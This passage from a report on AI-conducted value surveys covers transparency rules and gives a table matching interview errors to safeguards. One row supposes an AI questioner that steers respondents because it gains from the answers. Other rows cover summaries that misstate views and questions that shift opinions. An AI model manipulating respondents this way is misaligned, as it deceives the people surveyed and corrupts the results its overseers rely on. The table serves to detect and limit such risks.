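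The Act also has transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026 (COBALT, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). These generally require developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. They don't require an AI interviewer to explain why it chose a question.

### Matching safeguards to errors

Some safeguards only detect an error, while others also limit it. No measure in the table fully deals with a bias that all the wordings and models share.

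| Error | How to detect it | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive questions rely on a wrong model of people's values | Predict the answers to random control questions | Ask more random questions and revise the model |
| The questions omit something people care about | Ask everyone what was missing | Add it to the question bank |
| Wording or order favours one answer | Assign wordings and orders at random | Use tested questions and average over several versions |
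| The interviewer's manner favours one answer | Assign several AI interviewers and a plain form at random | Script comments and follow-ups as well as questions |
| Some kinds of people are more likely to take part | Compare the results with a probability sample | Draw a probability sample and follow up people who don't reply |
| The system steers people because it gains | Compare its questions with random ones and publish the log | Use a questioner that has no stake in the answers |
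| The summary misstates a person's view | Plant errors that respondents know to look for | Let respondents correct the summary |
| The questions change a person's view | Ask randomly assigned groups the same question later | Avoid arguments, praise and unsupported premises |
| All wordings and models share a slant | Compare them with questions written by people who disagree | Have people on opposing sides approve the questions |
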